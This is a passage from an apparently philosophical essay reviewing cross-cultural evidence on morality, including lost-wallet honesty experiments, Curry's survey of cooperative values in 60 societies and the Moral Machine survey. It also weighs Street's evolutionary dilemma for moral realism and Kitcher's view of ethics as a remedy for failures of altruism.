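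Differences between societies explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was among people in the same society. Hadza offers, for example, averaged 33% overall, but 40% in one large camp and 27% in several smaller ones.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues measured something closer to everyday conduct in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their assistants handed wallets to employees at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities, said they had found the wallet in the street, and left. The 17,303 wallets were transparent, and each held a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Nearly all held a key, and some held money, worth $13.45 in the United States and adjusted elsewhere for local prices. The researchers recorded who wrote to the owner within 100 days.

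Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of the wallets with it. Reporting was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Hardly anyone expected this. Members of the public predicted that reporting in the United States would fall from 73% with no money to 55% with the largest sum, and academic economists predicted a slight fall. People seem to have underestimated one another, as the Saudi men did when they underestimated their neighbours' support for women working.

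Fear of punishment does not appear to explain the result, because the money had much the same effect whether or not there were security cameras or other people in the room. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money, so employees were not pocketing the cash.

Leaving out the key, which was useful only to the owner, lowered reporting by about 9 percentage points, so some employees evidently cared about the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that a larger sum makes dishonesty more tempting but also makes it harder for people to avoid seeing themselves as thieves. This is plausible, although the evidence about feeling like a thief comes from people imagining that they kept a wallet.

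Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, points out that the assistant may also have prompted the employees to be honest, because he appeared to have decided against keeping the wallet himself. Someone who is alone when they find a wallet on a dark street has no such example to follow.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret than the effect of the money. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, with China at the bottom. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked how many wallets they could recover. Employees emailed only 27.4% of the owners, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets, according to NetEase's Chinese news report *中国人诚信度排名垫底?*. Many employees had apparently kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner to come back. FORRT's replication database,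 in its entry *Civic honesty around the globe*, classes the outcome as mixed because the email rate was similar to the original.

Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs…*, handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai. The wallets held no money, but each had a code for contacting the owner through WeChat, a messaging app that people in China use far more than email. Finders reported 59.3% of them. In an earlier experiment in China, the figure for wallets without money was 7%, but Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the experiments differed in several ways. In their online experiments, people who suspected a scam were less willing to report a wallet, and a message assuring them that it was safe made them even less willing.

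A ranking of countries by how often people email a lost wallet's owner partly reflects how much they use email and how much they fear a trick. The emails and the recovered wallets lead to nearly opposite conclusions about what Chinese society chooses to do with lost property.

### What people approve of

Experiments using games and wallets measure how people behave. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) studied what people approve of by searching anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. They used game theory to identify seven ways in which people can cooperate: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as good.

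In 3,460 paragraphs, the researchers found 962 moral judgments about these kinds of behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies and of helping family in 47, but of fairness in only nine. The count for fairness was low partly because it included only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing.

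Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to read accounts of 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most societies. But the accounts came from the same archive, so any bias in what anthropologists recorded could affect both studies. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and morality in 15 cultures, warns that research of this type suffers from missing data and unrepresentative samples.

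The figure of 961 out of 962 is also less impressive than it looks, because the coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to use either phrase without sounding favourable. Still, the figure is good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit. If many societies despised courage or thought it wrong to help a brother, the search should have found some.

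It is much weaker evidence that people agree about what to do. The coders counted avenging a relative's death as helping family, so the Kwakiutl raid that Benedict described might have been treated as evidence for the same universal value as a mother's care for her child. Curry and colleagues also could not measure how societies rank these values. They had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge where others cared more about keeping the peace.

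Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018, chose whom a self-driving car should kill if its brakes failed. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied across countries. For example, the preference for saving the young was weaker in a group of countries that included much of East Asia.

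The visitors were volunteers with internet access, so even 40 million decisions do not represent the world's population. They were also judging what a machine should do, and their answers had no consequences for them. In a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. Like the Californians who bought caged eggs and voted to ban them, they approved of one thing and preferred another for themselves, so a survey of approval would have given a different result from car sales.

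The qualities a society says it admires may not be the best guide to how its members behave. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* compares many societies and finds that emphasizing tolerance predicts cooperation better than emphasizing unselfishness.

### Testing the explanations

Of these studies, only the wallet experiments changed people's circumstances at random, so they are the best evidence about causes. They show what makes an employee more likely to contact a stranger who lost a wallet, but not how people came to think of keeping a wallet as theft. Researchers study that question mostly by comparing societies, and the comparisons fit several explanations.

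One explanation for good behaviour is reciprocity and reputation. People help others who may repay them, and behave well because their neighbours would hear about it if they didn't. If these were the only reasons, people would keep everything when nobody could find out. Many people did not, both in the anonymous dictator games and when an assistant handed them a wallet and left.

A more believable version is that people form habits in dealings where reputation matters and keep to them where it does not. This would explain why the Orma treated an experiment like a collection for a school. It would be hard to defend if people with the most to lose from a bad reputation were no more generous in anonymous games than anyone else. Henrich and colleagues found that offers tended to be higher in societies where people dealt more often with strangers, which we would not expect if generosity came mainly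 from living among people who gossip. But those societies also had bigger markets and settlements, so the comparison cannot separate these effects.

Another explanation is that useful norms spread because the groups that hold them grow or their neighbours copy them, while other norms die out. If so, the group a person grew up in should matter even when two groups live under the same conditions. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community intermarry, and the experimenters paired them at random, yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. Age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted very little, which also fits this explanation.

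Some results fit less well. In Mongolia, the Torguuds and Kazakhs made almost the same offers despite a long history of cultural differences. Hadza camps differed from one another even though people move freely between them, so players may have been adjusting to whoever was in their camp at the time. Differences between groups are also not evidence of selection on their own. Researchers would have to follow norms over several generations and show that the ones that spread had helped the groups that held them. Cohn and colleagues report that people return more wallets in countries with inclusive political institutions and with moral norms that extend to outsiders, but this too is only a correlation.

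Curry and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Societies that regard cooperation as bad in itself would refute this, but they looked for such societies and found none. Moral rules that have nothing to do with cooperation would also refute it, and critics think they have found many.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned rules about sex and the treatment of corpses. He doubted that people who are outraged by a man having sex with a pig think the man is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say has left both people and cattle hungry, and bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*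 similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

Curry and colleagues replied that people may protect cows because they see cows as family, and may disapprove of masturbation because it suggests that a man cannot attract a partner. If these count as solutions to problems of cooperation, it is hard to imagine a rule that would not. Curry and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint that moral rules sometimes do harm, which is that a generally useful rule can still work badly in new situations such as organ transplants. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use evolutionary game theory to develop a related idea, that a trade-off between efficiency and robustness explains rigid rules.

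The theory also predicts that a society will rank a value higher where the matching type of cooperation matters more, which could easily turn out false. The study of 60 societies could not test this, because it recorded only whether a value was present. Bloom also objected that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no idea of duty. Even if every moral rule helped people cooperate, we would still have to explain why we think breaking one is wrong and not just unhelpful.

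### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if one of these explanations is correct, and people value loyalty and courage because groups with those values survived, it does not follow that loyalty and courage are good. Hogan (2025) similarly argues in *Ethical Universals* that ethical patterns found in the literature of many cultures describe norms but have no prescriptive force. Curry and colleagues, for instance, expect people to regard some of the harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. They may be right about what people think, but few of us would tell the victims that this makes the harm acceptable.

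An explanation of our values could also give us a reason to doubt them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution to argue against realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. Parents who saw no reason to feed their children left few descendants, so nearly all of us think that we ought to feed ours. Street asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in, and argues that both possible answers are bad:

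- If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat. We could have ended up with true moral beliefs, but only by luck, just as a drifting boat could happen to reach Bermuda.
- If there is a relation, the obvious one is that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. But there is a simpler explanation. Believing that they should feed their children made people feed them, and the children survived whether or not the belief was true.

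The second answer seems fine for many other beliefs. Someone who misjudged the position of a cliff would fall off it, so natural selection favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs. It is much less obvious that selection would favour accurate beliefs about whether strangers matter as much as relatives, because someone who was wrong about that might well have more grandchildren.

Realists have replied in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common reply, that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If evolution's influence makes moral reasons depend on our attitudes, it should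 make reasons for belief depend on them too, and most people find it absurd that evidence is good only because of how we feel about it.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma doesn't add to the doubts realists already had, whether or not pain is usually bad for whoever feels it. If it is, then evolution led us to a true belief by making us dislike pain, and our ancestors did not need any special ability to detect moral truths. If it isn't, realists can admit that evolution misled us.

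This shows that a realist can hold a consistent position, but it is not very reassuring. Descendants of people who survived by taking revenge could equally argue that, if revenge is good, evolution led them to a true belief about it. To distinguish our case from theirs, we need a reason to trust our own starting point, and Street asked where that reason could come from.

Street says that antirealists avoid the dilemma because, if moral truths depend on our attitudes, it is no mystery that our attitudes match them. This argument supports the constitutive claim, but it also supports every other theory that makes value depend on attitudes, including theories on which it depends on each person's own. It gives no reason to replace Anna's attitudes with the town's total, or to prefer a majority vote to a Borda count. Explaining the attitudes by evolution might even make a defender of the constitutive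 claim less comfortable with the total, since she would be defining the good by feelings that people have partly because those feelings once helped their ancestors outbreed others.

The argument weakens the evidential claim more. If all human beings inherited a tendency to favour their relatives, all 60 societies in the anthropologists' accounts would approve of favouring relatives whether or not it was right. The procedural claim is mostly unaffected, because a vote can be a fair way to settle a dispute no matter where the voters got their opinions.

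### Kitcher's account of ethics as a remedy

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks the origin of ethics can help us judge it. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that our distant ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another enough to live together, but not enough to do so peacefully. They often ignored what others in the group wanted, which Kitcher calls failures of altruism, and had to spend a lot of time repairing the damage. At some point they began to discuss and agree on rules, such as one about sharing food. Following these rules made their behaviour more reliable than sympathy did.

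Kitcher therefore sees ethics as something like a technology. Its original function was to remedy failures of altruism, and a change in a moral code is progress if the new code does this better. Street's dilemma does not arise, because nobody had to discover a moral truth that existed before people did, but a society can still make its code worse.

Kitcher's theory resembles Copp's, which also judges moral codes by what they do for a society, but relies more on history. Much of that history is conjecture because there are no records of the first moral discussions. In the bargaining games, people care about others to a limited extent and differ in how they share, which fits Kitcher's theory reasonably well. It also fits rival accounts, such as Gilbert Harman's, in which moral rules are a bargain between people with unequal power. If the first rules mainly protected the strong, their function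 was perhaps never to remedy failures of altruism.

Even if Kitcher is right about the past, one can ask why the original function of ethics should guide us now. People may first have made clothes to keep warm, but we don't judge a wedding dress by its warmth. Kitcher accepts that ethics has acquired other functions over time and that these can conflict. He can reply that the original problem remains, because we still live close together and care too little about one another. That is a good reason to keep using ethics for this purpose, but it depends on most of us wanting to solve the problem today, not on our ancestors having wanted to.

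Unlike the constitutive claim, Kitcher's theory gives us grounds to condemn the vote by 900 residents to stop a minority of 100 from owning land. The law is a large-scale failure of altruism and would probably cause the sort of conflict moral rules are meant to prevent. The size of the majority makes no difference. A code that kept the peace inside the town by directing everyone's hostility at the next town would be harder to condemn, unless the group whose conflicts matter includes the neighbours.

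Kitcher still gives choice an important role. He does not think there are moral experts who can tell the rest of us what to do, and suggests that people should revise their codes through a discussion that includes everyone's point of view. The participants should know the relevant facts and try to respond to one another's wishes. This is a form of idealised choice, so someone has to decide who takes part and what to do if they still disagree. But Kitcher can explain why we should idealise at all, which was so difficult for the constitutive claim. People who are well informed and take one another seriously are more likely to find rules that remedy failures of altruism, and we can check later whether the rules worked.

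It is less clear what we would check for the cages. If failures of altruism towards hens count, the cages are a very large failure, with 40,000 victims. If only failures between people count, the council would need to ask whether the ban had made the residents get on better, which might depend mainly on the price of eggs. Measuring the town's behaviour more carefully would not show whether failures towards hens should count.
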